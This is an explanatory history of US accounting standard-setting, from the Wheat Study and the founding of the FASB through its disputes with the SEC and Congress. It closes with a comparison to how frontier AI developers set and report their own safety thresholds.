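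The Opinion was hard to follow. The Institute's staff wrote a booklet to explain it and issued more than 50,000 copies. Critics compared Opinions like this to a cookbook. William Paton, a veteran accounting professor, thought the Board should never have tackled the subject and complained that it was issuing "hard-and-fast rules and directives". James Needham, an SEC commissioner, admitted that the Opinion was not easy but said it had to be complicated to end all the abuses.

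Wheat and colleagues mostly sided with Needham. They replied that good cooks do not sneer at cookbooks, and would not think much of a recipe that called for "a fair amount of flour". They thought critics would have accused the Board of uttering platitudes if it had kept to generalities. But they warned the Board against trying to cover every conceivable case, and agreed with critics that it explained its reasons too little.

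The history of both subjects supports their reply. The committee's 1957 bulletin on mergers and the Board's Opinion No. 9 were both fairly general, and both failed once companies had enough to gain from reading them generously. A detailed rule at least makes violations clearer, although it also shows companies what they have to design around.

### A thousand critics

Accountants were already losing confidence in the Board before the final vote on mergers. In August 1969 Robert Trueblood, a former member, said that the Board had accomplished too little for the people and money it had used. An Institute committee reported the same year that many accountants thought published dissents had damaged the Board's image more than almost anything else. It recommended leaving dissents out of any Opinion that won a two-thirds majority. The Institute did not take this advice, so Opinion No. 16 included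 dissents in which six Board members explained why they thought it was wrong.

Some of the criticism came from large audit firms that supplied the Board with members. Arthur Andersen had publicly denounced the merger draft. Arthur Young & Company later complained about the "interpretations" that the Institute's staff had been issuing since 1969 to explain or extend the Opinions. The firm objected that these did not need a two-thirds vote, and thought the Board was in effect issuing a second class of authoritative pronouncement under someone else's name. Philip Defliese, the Board's chairman, said in 1971 that in 12 years it had produced "four statements, 21 opinions, and a thousand critics".

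In January 1971 the Institute's directors called 35 prominent accountants from 21 firms to a two-day conference on how it should set standards. Marshall Armstrong, the Institute's president, told them that the profession faced at least a serious challenge to its ability to carry out its public responsibilities, if not a crisis of confidence. The conference recommended two studies, which became Trueblood's inquiry into the objectives of financial statements and Wheat's into how to set accounting standards. In February the American Accounting Association's executive committee called for an inquiry of its own but put the idea aside when the Institute announced Wheat's study.

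## What did the Wheat Study find, and how was the FASB built?

The Institute asked Francis Wheat's group to work out how to change the Accounting Principles Board "to attain better results faster". In March 1972, after a year's work, the group's seven members unanimously recommended replacing the Board with seven paid, full-time standard-setters with no other job. The Institute adopted the plan with few changes, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in July 1973. The FASB's members no longer worked for audit firms or companies, but the board still needed money from the large audit firms and needed the SEC to make companies follow its standards.

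### Who sat on the Study and what they heard

Four of the seven people in the group were neither practicing CPAs nor members of the Institute: Wheat, Roger Smith of General Motors, the investment banker Thomas Pryor and the accounting professor David Solomons. The other three, John Biegler of Price Waterhouse, Arnold Levine of J. K. Lasser and Wallace Olson of Alexander Grant, were partners in accounting firms.

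Wheat and colleagues' task was to examine how a standard-setter should work, not whether the Board's Opinions were right. They met for 14 days in all and held a two-day public hearing in November 1971, where 17 people and organizations spoke. They received 23 other position papers and met twice with the SEC. They did not discuss their conclusions with the Institute's directors or staff until they had finished.

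Robert Trueblood, whose own study of the objectives of accounts was running at the same time, spoke only for his firm, Touche Ross, according to the transcript of the hearing in the AICPA's *Proceedings* (1971). The firm wanted a paid board of five to seven members, with at least half of the effort going into research. Pryor asked whether accountants would accept the decisions of such a small group. Trueblood said they would, even though some firms might never have a seat. He thought the plan could cost $8 million to $10 million, which was not much more than the profession was already spending, counting everybody's time.

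Wheat's group did count everybody's time, and arrived at a much lower figure.

### What the old Board cost

By the end of 1971, the Board had held 68 meetings totaling 175 days. It met for two days in 1960 and for 27 in 1971. Most members seemed to spend half to two-thirds of their time on its work, without pay, and most brought an adviser. The Board commonly received 500 to 1,000 letters about a single exposure draft.

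The Institute expected to spend $668,000 on the Board in 1971–72. Wheat's group estimated that members and their assistants also worked 40,000 hours a year, worth $2 million at $50 an hour, and had $125,000 of travel and meeting expenses. The total was almost $2.8 million, and the members' firms paid about three-quarters of it. The total is rough because the hourly rate was a guess, but the volunteers' work was clearly expensive.

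Wheat and colleagues thought that pressure from a Board member's partners might be a greater danger than pressure from clients. A firm that gives up more than half of a senior partner's time will probably care how he votes. A large firm could keep clients away from its Board member, and pressures from clients who wanted different things might cancel out. The group found it difficult to judge how serious the risk from clients was, and put more weight on appearances. If enough people believed that the Board gave in to industry, that belief weakened the Board even if it was wrong.

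The evidence of delay was firmer, since the group could count the months that Opinions and research studies had taken.

### Why not a government agency?

Wheat's group first considered whether a private body should set accounting standards at all. Federal agencies already set standards for air safety, cars, food and drugs. People who wanted the same for accounting argued that the public interest was too important to leave to a body that did not answer directly to Congress. They also said that accounting standards had the effect of law, so whoever wrote them should follow the procedures that bind federal agencies. They believed a government body would be free of conflicts of interest and could more easily draw on lawyers and economists.

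The group gave four reasons for keeping the work private:

- Agencies might be more open to political pressure.
- Regulators' accounting rules had tended to go stale, as the Interstate Commerce Commission's had for railroads.
- Leading accountants would give less of their time, and might become mere advocates for their clients.
- The SEC had no authority over the great number of private businesses, so the country could end up with two sets of standards.

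The group's example of political pressure was Congress's decision in 1971 to protect both ways of accounting for the investment credit. This is an odd example, because Congress overrode a private body and could do the same to its successor. The argument about staleness is stronger, though the SEC was generally thought to have a better record than the railroad regulator. The SEC and the New York and American stock exchanges all told the group that they preferred a private standard-setter, and a government takeover would have been hard to arrange without the SEC's cooperation.

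Wheat and colleagues thought a private board could succeed only if business, accountants, the SEC and the public accepted its standards. They expected this to happen under five conditions:

1. The board is independent and objective, and looks it.
2. People who work in financial reporting take a significant part in the process.
3. The board issues a standard only after a public procedure in which it hears and considers everyone with an interest.
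4. Its standards are well reasoned, fit agreed objectives, leave room for judgment where appropriate, and seem useful to investors and the public.
5. Accountants support the standards when they audit companies.

The old Board had failed to meet the last condition in 1962, when large audit firms refused to follow its Opinion on the investment credit. The first two are hard to meet together, because the people who know most about financial reporting usually work for companies or their auditors.

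### Full-time or part-time?

The best argument for part-time members was that they stayed in touch with everyday practice. They also had help from their firms' researchers, and a large board could represent many kinds of accountant. Wheat and colleagues thought this model had probably been right in 1959. But they pointed out that the more its defenders valued a member's ties to his firm, the harder it was for them to claim that he was loyal only to the Board.

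Full-time members would have no such ties while they served, and could work on a problem continuously. Even on the old Board, a strong majority favored a full-time chairman. Wheat's group thought limited terms would keep members from losing touch with business.

Full-time service also helped with the question of whether to admit corporate finance executives, because an executive who joined the board would have to leave his company first. One member of the old Board objected that admitting executives would be like "having the baseball batter calling the balls and strikes". The group also replied that the batter could still have a say in the rules of the game. That is true, but it is a weaker answer, because an executive would presumably vote for rules that favored his company.

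### Two boards, an appeals body or SEC rules?

Several experienced firms and individuals wanted to split the work between a senior board for basic principles and another body for detailed applications. At the hearing, Wheat tested this idea on Trueblood using the example of Opinion No. 18, which covered the equity method. Under this method, a company with a large stake in another reports its share of the other's profit as its own. Trueblood thought the principle would fit into a paragraph or two, with the percentages and exceptions set out separately. Wheat doubted that anyone could settle a principle without working through its consequences.

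Philip Defliese, the old Board's chairman, gave an example that supported Wheat. The Board had unanimously told companies that issued convertible bonds to divide the money they received between the debt and the right to exchange it for shares. It withdrew the requirement after finding that it was impractical and sometimes produced bizarre results. Wheat's group also expected two boards to argue over which questions belonged to each, so it kept the work with one board.

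People wanted an appeals body for two reasons. Some wanted a second chance to change or repeal a standard. The group thought this would cause long delays and repeated work, and that critics could ask the board to reconsider instead. Others wanted relief for a company in unusual circumstances. The group saw no need for another body to provide this, because companies that filed with the SEC could already ask its chief accountant for an exception. But it agreed with critics that the SEC should publish its important rulings on such requests, as SEC commissioner Robert Healy had suggested in 1937.

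At least two critics proposed that a standard should take effect only once the SEC had adopted it as a formal rule. Wheat and colleagues admitted that this would have prevented the defeat over the investment credit in 1963, because the Board could not have issued an Opinion that the SEC then refused to enforce. But they rejected the proposal because the SEC would have to publish each standard for comment again and might revise it heavily. They thought able people would be less willing to work on standards that another body could rewrite. They also thought many Opinions depended too much on an accountant's judgment to make good legal rules.

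These objections are reasonable, but as a result the new board would have no more assurance of the SEC's support than the old one had, and the group noted that the SEC could still overrule it. The group also decided against making the board an official self-regulatory agency under federal law, like the securities dealers' association, partly because the SEC might then start supervising auditing and professional ethics too.

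### The design

The plan called for three bodies. A Financial Accounting Foundation would appoint the members of the other two, raise money and review the structure from time to time. The FASB would write the standards, and an unpaid advisory council would help it choose its priorities and set up task forces, and would comment on drafts.

| Defect of the old Board | Remedy in the new design |
|---|---|
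| Members kept their jobs, so people doubted their independence | Members cut all business ties and earn $75,000 to $100,000 a year |
| Eighteen part-time members worked slowly | Seven full-time members serve five-year terms, renewable once |
| Only CPAs who belonged to the Institute could serve | Three of the seven members need not be CPAs |
| The Board was a committee of the Institute | A separate foundation, with nine trustees, appoints the members |
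| Few people outside the profession helped to prepare Opinions | About 20 advisers from varied occupations, and task forces open to any expert |
| Opinions gave too few reasons, and printed dissents weakened them | Each standard sets out the arguments on both sides; dissents go in the public minutes |
| Institute staff issued interpretations without a formal Board vote | The FASB issues interpretations in its own name |
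| Research was slow and often missed what the Board needed | The FASB controls its research, and researchers work full-time where possible |
| Members' firms bore most of the cost | The foundation raises $2.5 million to $3 million a year |

The Institute kept a large role. Its president would be a trustee, and its directors would appoint the other eight, including four CPAs in public practice. The remaining four would be two financial executives, a financial analyst and an accounting professor, chosen from their own organizations' nominees. Most decisions would need six of the nine votes, so the president and the four CPAs could not appoint anyone by themselves. Wheat and colleagues wanted the Institute involved because they thought auditors would be less likely to enforce standards from a body that seemed foreign to them. They gave four of the seven FASB seats to CPAs from public practice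 for the same reason.

The FASB would need votes from five of its seven members to issue a standard. At 71 percent, this was slightly stricter than the old Board's two-thirds rule, which critics had blamed for weak compromises. Wheat's group accepted the risk of weak compromises because they did not want the FASB to issue controversial standards with little outside support. Any three members could block a standard, and the four CPAs needed at least one other member's vote to pass one.

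### How the Institute adopted the plan

The AICPA's *Report of Special Committee to Implement the Wheat Report* (1972) is dated May 1, less than five weeks after Wheat's group signed its own report. The foundation and the FASB were created that year, and the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* describes the recommendations as "substantially implemented". On July 1, 1973, the FASB replaced the old Board as the body whose standards auditors had to uphold under Rule 203 of the AICPA's ethics code.

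The Financial Accounting Foundation's *Statement of Position on Study Entitled, "The Accounting Establishment"* (1977) describes how the plan worked in practice. Wheat's group had said only that trustees should stay out of day-to-day operations. The foundation's by-laws went further and barred trustees from using the budget to make the FASB take up or drop a project. The by-laws also relaxed the requirement for the four CPA seats. Members had to have worked mainly in public practice but did not have to come straight from it.

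Marshall Armstrong, who had appointed Wheat's group as the Institute's president, became the FASB's first chairman. He came from a regional firm in Indianapolis rather than one of the eight largest. Three others who joined in 1973 came from outside public practice:

- Arthur Litke had been in charge of accounting at the Federal Power Commission.
- Robert Mays had just retired as controller of Exxon.
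- Robert Sprouse was a professor who had helped write the 1962 study of principles that the old Board rejected.

Donald Kirk gave up a partnership at Price Waterhouse to join the FASB. Walter Schuetze, another early member, later went back to the audit firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. Members could not make any arrangement with a future employer before telling the trustees they planned to leave, but no rule could stop them from hoping their old firms would take them back. Wheat's group had expected most members to return to their careers, and saw the prospect of returning as a way to attract good people.

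### Who paid

Wheat and colleagues left the choice of funding to the trustees. They considered a surcharge on audit fees and another on companies listed on the stock exchanges, but did not expect either to be popular. They thought voluntary contributions might be the most practical way to start, and the audit firm Haskins & Sells had already offered $1 million over five years.

The trustees took this route. An association within the Institute agreed to try to raise at least $2 million a year from the accounting profession through 1977. The eight largest firms each pledged $200,000 a year, a total of $1.6 million. The FASB cost more than planned, with operating expenses of about $4.2 million in 1976, and the eight firms' pledges equaled 38 percent of that. Companies and financial institutions also contributed, and the foundation sold publications.

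The Financial Accounting Foundation insisted that nobody had used money to influence a standard, and pointed to cases in which the FASB had gone against large firms and their clients. But Wheat's group had wanted a visibly independent board. The FASB's members had left their firms, but the firms still paid a large part of their salaries. In 1977 the trustees planned to cap each contribution at the lesser of $50,000 and 1 percent of the FASB's operating expenses.

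### Trueblood's objectives

Trueblood's group finished in October 1973, three months after the FASB started. The group's nine members had asked more than 5,000 companies, firms, unions and other organizations for their views, conducted over 50 interviews and held three days of hearings. In the AICPA's *Objectives of Financial Statements* (1973), they concluded that the basic objective was to "provide information useful for making economic decisions".

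In 1961, Maurice Moonitz had refused to start from usefulness because he would first have had to decide who the users were. Trueblood's group decided that accounts should serve people outside the company rather than its managers. It assumed that these readers want to predict and compare how much cash their decisions will bring them. The group conceded that nobody knew readers' needs with certainty, so its assumption was partly an educated guess.

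The FASB could judge any accounting method against the objective, but the objective did not always determine which method to choose. For example, a reader trying to predict a firm's cash might want both LIFO's profit figure and FIFO's inventory figure.

The group did not ask the Institute to vote on its conclusions, which it thought should "stand or fall" on their merits. It hoped the FASB would use them to test proposed standards.

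### Release No. 150

On December 20, 1973, the SEC gave the FASB some of the support that the Wheat plan could not guarantee. Accounting Series Release No. 150, the SEC's *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973), built on the agency's 1938 test of "substantial authoritative support". The SEC would treat the FASB's standards as having this support and any contrary method as having none.

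This would have changed the outcome of the investment credit dispute in 1963, because large audit firms could not have given authority to a method the standard-setter had ruled out. A company could use another method only if unusual circumstances made the standard misleading, or if the SEC decided otherwise.

The SEC gave the same status to the old committee's bulletins and the old Board's Opinions until the FASB replaced them. Some of these still let companies choose between methods, such as FIFO and LIFO, so the FASB would have to narrow the choice before the SEC's policy could make accounts comparable.

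### Arthur Andersen goes to court

Arthur Andersen & Co. petitioned the SEC to revoke the release in *Request for Action by Commission With Respect to Certain Rules and Pronouncements* (1976). The firm argued that the SEC had turned about 700 pages of private pronouncements into federal rules without following the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments. The SEC had also given the same force to every future FASB standard.

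Wheat's group had considered a similar argument in 1972 and dismissed it, partly because the SEC had never come close to explicitly delegating its authority to the old Board. Release No. 150 made that reason much weaker. The group had also rejected the idea of making standards into formal SEC rules, and Andersen was now saying that the SEC had done this anyway, without taking public comments.

Andersen's second complaint was about a requirement the SEC introduced in 1975. When a company changed its accounting method, its auditor had to state whether the new method was preferable. If a client switched from FIFO to LIFO, Andersen would have to say whether LIFO was better. If it said yes, it would cast doubt on every client that still used FIFO, and another audit firm might give the opposite answer. Andersen wanted the SEC or the FASB to choose between the methods through a proper procedure.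 This was a fair point, because the SEC was asking each audit firm to settle a question that the standard-setters had left open since 1947.

In July 1976 the SEC refused to withdraw the 1975 requirement and asked for public comment on Andersen's other requests. Andersen sued two days later. In September the court denied a preliminary injunction, calling Release No. 150 "a method by which the SEC will evaluate accounting principles" rather than a substantive rule (Large, 1979, *SEC Accounting Series Release No. 150*). The SEC (1976) likewise defended the release as a statement of policy that continued its practice since 1938. In March 1978 the court dismissed the case because Andersen lacked standing to sue.

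Large was not persuaded, because the SEC had written the release in absolute terms that left accountants no choice but to comply. He thought that made it a rule, whatever the agency called it. But he doubted that a victory would have gained Andersen much. The firm had challenged an earlier release on similar grounds in 1973, and the SEC had responded by holding the public proceedings it had skipped and then reaffirming the policy.

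## Why did the profession's two bodies fail, and did the FASB escape the same fate?

The Committee on Accounting Procedure lasted 20 years and the Accounting Principles Board 14. The FASB has set standards since 1973, so it has outlasted both. But the Accounting Principles Board also failed by giving up rules it believed in when powerful people objected, and the FASB has done the same. The FASB's members had no clients to please and the SEC had endorsed it, but companies that disliked a standard could still appeal to the SEC or to Congress.

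### Five explanations

Observers disagreed about what was wrong with the two earlier bodies. Wheat and colleagues stressed that members kept their jobs while serving, which made outsiders doubt their independence. But they did not think auditors were worse placed than anyone else. They thought an auditor with clients in many industries would find it easier to take the public's side than an equally honest executive who worked for one company. In the 1962 vote on the investment credit, four of the eight largest audit firms backed the method that gave their clients lower profits, which suggests that clients' interests did not always decide what firms supported.

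Leonard Spacek and the Seidman committee blamed the lack of agreed concepts, which made it hard for the Board to defend its choices. But concepts alone might not have produced agreement, because the members disagreed about what accounts were for.

Others thought the Board failed because nobody had to follow its Opinions. Most auditors followed them anyway, so this explanation matters mainly for the few Opinions that large firms fiercely opposed.

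Charles Horngren blamed the SEC for leaving the Board without dependable support. He wrote that the Board worked for no salary and had "just enough freedom to want to continue the arrangement". Leonard Savoie, the Institute executive who oversaw the Board, took a similar view in a 1974 article quoted by Zeff. He wrote that the SEC could keep its accounting staff small, use the Board's experts and let the Board take almost all the criticism. John Burton, who called the relationship a partnership, said it worked best in an atmosphere of "mutual nonsurprise". That doesn't really answer Horngren, because the SEC could still overrule the Board even when the Board knew what to expect.

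The last explanation is that no arrangement could have satisfied everyone. An accounting standard can lower a company's reported profit, and the company may fight it no matter who wrote it. Horngren argued in "The Marketing of Accounting Standards" (1973) that standards were as much a product of politics as of logic or evidence. If he was right, a better board would produce better-argued standards but still face much the same opposition.

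### Did they fail at all?

Wheat and colleagues recommended closing the Board but credited it with notable improvements in financial reporting. In a statement of April 1977, the FASB defended both its predecessors, arguing that they had made significant progress in reducing the number of alternative methods (U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management, *Accounting and Auditing Practices and Procedures*, 1977). The FASB had a reason to praise private standard-setting, because it was trying to stop a federal takeover at the time, but there is evidence for its claim.

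Zeff counts Opinion No. 21, issued in 1971, among the Board's successes. Suppose a company sells land for a promise of $1,000 in five years, with no interest. Before the Opinion, it might have recorded a sale of $1,000. But if the buyer would normally pay 8 percent to borrow, the promise is worth about $681 today. Under the Opinion, the company records a sale of $681 and reports the other $319 as interest over the five years. The rule stopped companies from raising their sales figures by charging high prices and no interest.

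Robert Sprouse and Maurice Moonitz had already proposed discounting future payments in this way in 1962, in the study that the Board rejected as too radical. The Board could therefore change practice substantially, but it took nine years to adopt this idea and applied it to only one kind of transaction.

Whether the two bodies failed depends partly on what people expected of them. They did fairly well at eliminating methods that few respectable accountants would defend, but badly at choosing between two methods when large companies and audit firms supported each. Comparability depends on settling those cases.

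### Should the SEC have kept the job?

Robert Chatov, a professor of management at the State University of New York at Buffalo, thought the SEC made the crucial mistake before either body had issued anything. In April 1977 he told the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management that the SEC had given up control of accounting rules within 27 months of starting work. He dated the decision to December 1936, more than a year before Accounting Series Release No. 4. In January 1937, the SEC sent the Institute its first batch of disputed accounting questions.

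Chatov did not put this down to weak or dishonest commissioners. He thought regulatory commissions generally drift toward agreement with the industries they regulate:

- Officials deal with the same people for years, and most people find constant hostility exhausting.
- A commission depends on the industry for information.
- Staff move between the two, and the industry may offer officials good jobs.
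- Presidents informally check with the industry before nominating commissioners.

Chatov thought that a commission ends up acting as a kind of staff for the whole group, keeping the peace among its members. He saw the merger boom as the clearest case, because SEC chairmen only warned that the agency might have to act if the profession did not. He concluded that the SEC would never take back the job of setting accounting standards. He supported giving it to another federal body, such as the General Accounting Office or one like the Cost Accounting Standards Board, which wrote rules for defense contracts.

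Chatov's account fits the SEC's reluctance to write standards, but it is hard to test. The SEC overruled the Board several times, but Chatov allowed for temporary conflicts within a long-run agreement, so it is difficult to say what the SEC could have done to prove him wrong. If commissions drift toward the people they regulate, a new federal agency might well do so too. Federal control also would not have protected the rule on the investment credit from Congress in 1971.

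### What the FASB could do that the Board could not

In 1973 the new board had full-time members, an ethics rule that bound auditors to its standards, and the SEC's formal endorsement. It soon used this authority to impose a single method of accounting for research and development, where companies had been choosing among several. Some charged the cost against profit at once, while others carried it as an asset and charged it later. Of two companies that each spent $10 million on research, one might report up to $10 million more profit than the other that year.

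In October 1974, in Statement No. 2, the FASB told companies to record nearly all research and development costs as expenses immediately. Critics feared that small technology companies would find it harder to raise money. The Commerce Department interviewed 40 lenders and investors, along with some small companies and accountants, and concluded that the effect on firms that had been deferring these costs should not be significant. No group of large audit firms refused to follow the standard, as some had refused to follow an earlier one in 1962. By 1977 there were almost no known cases of the SEC accepting accounts that departed from an FASB standard.

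The FASB did this before it had agreed on any concepts. It issued the six statements of its conceptual framework between 1978 and 1985. So a board without a framework could choose one method and keep it in force, which counts against Spacek's explanation. The framework may have improved later standards, but in 1999 Zeff thought it was still unclear how it had influenced them.

### The Senate staff's attack

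In December 1976 the staff of the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management, chaired by Lee Metcalf, concluded that the FASB was independent "in name only". The subcommittee's *Summary of The Accounting Establishment* (1976) describes the alleged chain of control from the eight largest audit firms to the FASB. The firms dominated the Institute. The Institute's directors could remove the trustees they elected to the Financial Accounting Foundation, and the trustees could remove the FASB's members. Eight of the nine trustees and six of the seven FASB members belonged to the Institute.

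The staff also followed the money. The foundation received $4.13 million in contributions in 1975:

| Source | Contribution in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Eight largest audit firms | $1,600,000 |
| Rest of the accounting profession | $459,076 |
| Companies | $1,928,349 |
| National Association of Accountants | $75,000 |
| Financial Analysts Federation | $7,000 |
| American Accounting Association (professors) | $6,876 |

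Auditors and companies gave nearly all of the total. Financial analysts, who used accounts to advise investors, gave less than 0.2 percent.

These figures show that the FASB depended on the people its standards affected, but not that they controlled its votes. The membership counts are even weaker evidence, because almost every partner in a leading audit firm belonged to the Institute. The staff argued more convincingly from the FASB's results. It counted 12 standards in three years, two of which allowed alternative methods, and thought none had seriously threatened established business interests. It also cited a list of 31 kinds of transaction that companies could report in 80 ways. The FASB answered that the list dated from 1965 and left out 12 years of progress. That was a fair objection, and the FASB's standard on research costs answered the rest of the staff's argument fairly well.

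The staff wanted the federal government to set accounting standards. The subcommittee published its final report, *Improving the Accountability of Publicly Owned Corporations and Their Auditors* (1977), the following November, and Congress left the job with the FASB. But the staff's criticism prompted reforms, which Zeff dates to 1978. The Institute's directors lost their exclusive power to elect the trustees, and the FASB no longer had to reserve four seats for accountants from public practice. The FASB also opened its meetings to the public and reduced the votes needed to issue a standard from five of seven to four.

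### Oil wells and stock options

The reforms did not help the FASB in its next big dispute, with the SEC. Suppose an oil company drills ten wells for $1 million each and finds oil in two. Under the "successful efforts" method, it charges the $8 million spent on dry wells against profit immediately. Under "full cost", it can treat all $10 million as the cost of finding the oil and charge it gradually as it sells the oil. In December 1977 the FASB required a form of successful efforts. Many smaller exploration companies used full cost, and they argued that lower reported profits would make it harder for them to raise money. In August 1978 the SEC announced that it would accept either method, and the FASB suspended the main part of its standard early in 1979. According to Zeff, an SEC chief accountant tried to revive the idea of a single method in 1986 and failed. The FASB had full-time members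 and a binding ethics rule in 1978, so its defeat is good evidence for Horngren's view that a standard-setter could do little without the SEC.

The dispute over stock options lasted longer. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a company pays its engineers $10 million in salaries, its profit before tax falls by $10 million. But under a 1972 Opinion of the old Board, a company that gave them ordinary options worth $10 million usually recorded no expense if the fixed price was at least the market price on the day of the grant.

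In June 1993 the FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of the stock options they gave employees and charge it against profit. It reasoned that employees accept options in place of other pay, so the company is using something valuable to buy their work. Opponents replied that no cash leaves the company and that nobody can value such options reliably. The second objection is more serious, but accountants already estimated other uncertain costs, and an estimate of zero was plainly wrong for most options. Technology companies also warned that the rule would hurt new businesses, but that was an argument about economic policy, not about how to measure profit.

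The opponents appealed to Congress. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging the FASB to drop the proposal. One senator also introduced a bill that would have required SEC approval for every new standard. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, advised the FASB to back down, and later said he regretted that advice. In 1995 the FASB issued a standard that encouraged companies to record the expense but let them disclose its effect in the notes instead.

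The FASB tried again after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made Congress less sympathetic to companies' complaints. Many companies had also begun to record the expense voluntarily. In July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five highest-paid executives. The Senate did not pass it, and in December the FASB required companies to record the expense.

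The FASB had full-time members in both 1995 and 2004, and its conceptual framework had been in place since 1985, so neither can explain why it lost the first time and won the second. The change in politics probably explains most of the difference, but the FASB's funding had also changed.

### A secure income and a new crisis

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to the scandals, replaced the donations that the Senate staff had criticized with a compulsory annual fee on publicly traded companies. Larger companies pay more, and the SEC reviews the fee each year. A company or audit firm can no longer threaten to stop giving the FASB money because it dislikes a standard, but Congress could change the arrangement by amending the law.

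The financial crisis soon tested the FASB's new independence. Suppose a bank bought a bond for $100. Buyers now offer only $60, but the bank expects to lose just $10 in missed payments if it keeps the bond. If the bank had to treat the fall as more than temporary, it would report a loss of $40. Banks argued that desperate sellers pushed prices down in a panic, and that reporting such losses made healthy banks look close to failure. But many investors wanted the market price because a bank might underestimate its own losses.

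At a House hearing on March 12, 2009, members of Congress demanded quick changes and threatened to legislate. On April 2 the FASB voted to relax its rules. A bank that did not intend to sell the bond, and was unlikely to have to, could now report only the $10 in net income. It still had to show the other $30 as a reduction in equity, so a careful reader could find the full loss. The banks had a reasonable argument about forced sales, and the FASB might eventually have accepted some of it. But the board normally spent months consulting people, and this time it acted within three weeks of the hearing, so the threats very likely influenced its decision.

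Compulsory funding therefore did not protect the FASB from Congress. Zeff also notes that in 2020 Congress twice postponed the effective date of a later standard on credit losses. In his view, companies and banks have increasingly asked members of Congress since the 1990s to make the FASB retreat.

However, the FASB's famous defeats are not a fair sample of its work. In 1990 it required companies to record the cost of retired workers' health care while the employees were still earning the benefit, instead of waiting until they paid the bills. The Financial Executives Institute opposed this standard, which Zeff thinks led companies to manage a huge liability more rationally. In 1997 the FASB overcame the banks' appeal to Congress and approved a standard on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

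### What three cases can separate

Each of the five explanations implies a condition that a successful standard-setter would need. The three bodies met them to different degrees:

| Condition | Committee, 1939–1959 | Board, 1959–1973 | FASB, since 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have no clients or other employer | No | Mostly no | Yes, while they serve |
| Agreed concepts | No | No | Partly, from 1978 |
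| Auditors must follow its standards | No | Only in 1973 | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Dependable SEC support | No | No | Usually, but not in 1978 |
| No organized opposition | No; utilities sued in 1959 | No; companies won over Congress in 1971 | No; companies and banks went to Congress |

All three bodies faced organized opposition, so it can't explain why the first two closed and the FASB survived. It helps explain why the FASB kept having to retreat even after the other conditions had improved. But a complete explanation must also account for the times the opposition lost, as it did over stock options in 2004.

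Full-time members, the binding ethics rule and the SEC's endorsement all arrived within months of one another in 1973, so the table cannot show which mattered most. If only one had changed, it would be easier to tell whether the old Board's main problem was its members' outside jobs or its lack of authority.

The FASB's history helps separate some of the explanations for the earlier bodies' failure. The 1974 standard on research costs shows that a board could impose a single method without agreed concepts. The oil and gas dispute shows that losing the SEC's support could defeat a standard even when the other improvements were in place. But the SEC's influence is not fully separate from that of Congress, which oversees the SEC and controls its budget. When Levitt advised the FASB to give way on stock options, he was responding to Congress as well as to the merits of the standard.

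The FASB may also have survived partly because it retreated. If it had insisted on its options standard in 1995, Congress might have passed the bill giving the SEC a veto over every standard, leaving the FASB little more than an adviser. The old Board had also retreated, on the investment credit and on mergers, but that did not save it. The FASB may have withstood its retreat because it had more credibility to begin with, thanks to its full-time members and the SEC's endorsement.

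## Who sets the criteria for AI safety claims today?

No organization sets standards for AI safety the way the FASB does for company accounts. As of December 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, also write most of the criteria for deciding whether those models are safe enough. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, but the auditors do not yet have a common standard.

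AI developers usually write the criteria for their own safety claims and judge whether their models meet them. For example, if a developer claims that its new model cannot give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, the developer has usually decided what counts as serious help, which test to use and what score to allow. Once the test has been run, the developer usually also judges whether the model passed. An outsider may check that judgment, but the developer negotiates what the outsider may see and publish.

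### Three thresholds for one danger

AI developers publish their criteria in safety frameworks. These set thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk at which the developer promises to act, for example by tightening its security. Several frameworks have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models could then improve faster than people learn to control them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of this threshold, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year defined the danger differently.

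| Framework | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High" level) | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 (automation level) | The model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost |

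Suppose a company's AI tools give every researcher an able assistant and make progress 1.8 times as fast, but cannot replace a whole team. The company has crossed OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. It has not crossed Anthropic's either, unless it expects to reach a factor of two. Three companies in this position, each using a different one of these thresholds, could truthfully publish different answers about whether they had crossed theirs.

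The frameworks at least let a reader see that the answers are not comparable. An investor could convert a LIFO profit to FIFO if the company published the current cost of its inventory, but there is no obvious way to convert a rate of progress into a number of assistants. The best defense of this variety is that nobody knows which warning sign will appear first, so if every company had to use the same measure, they might all miss the same danger.

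A company can also change its thresholds from one report to the next. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, but readers have to account for them when comparing the report with the previous one.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research contains a number, so it should be easier to check than most. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR objected, among other things, that a survey on how people used the model was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and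 question framing.

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

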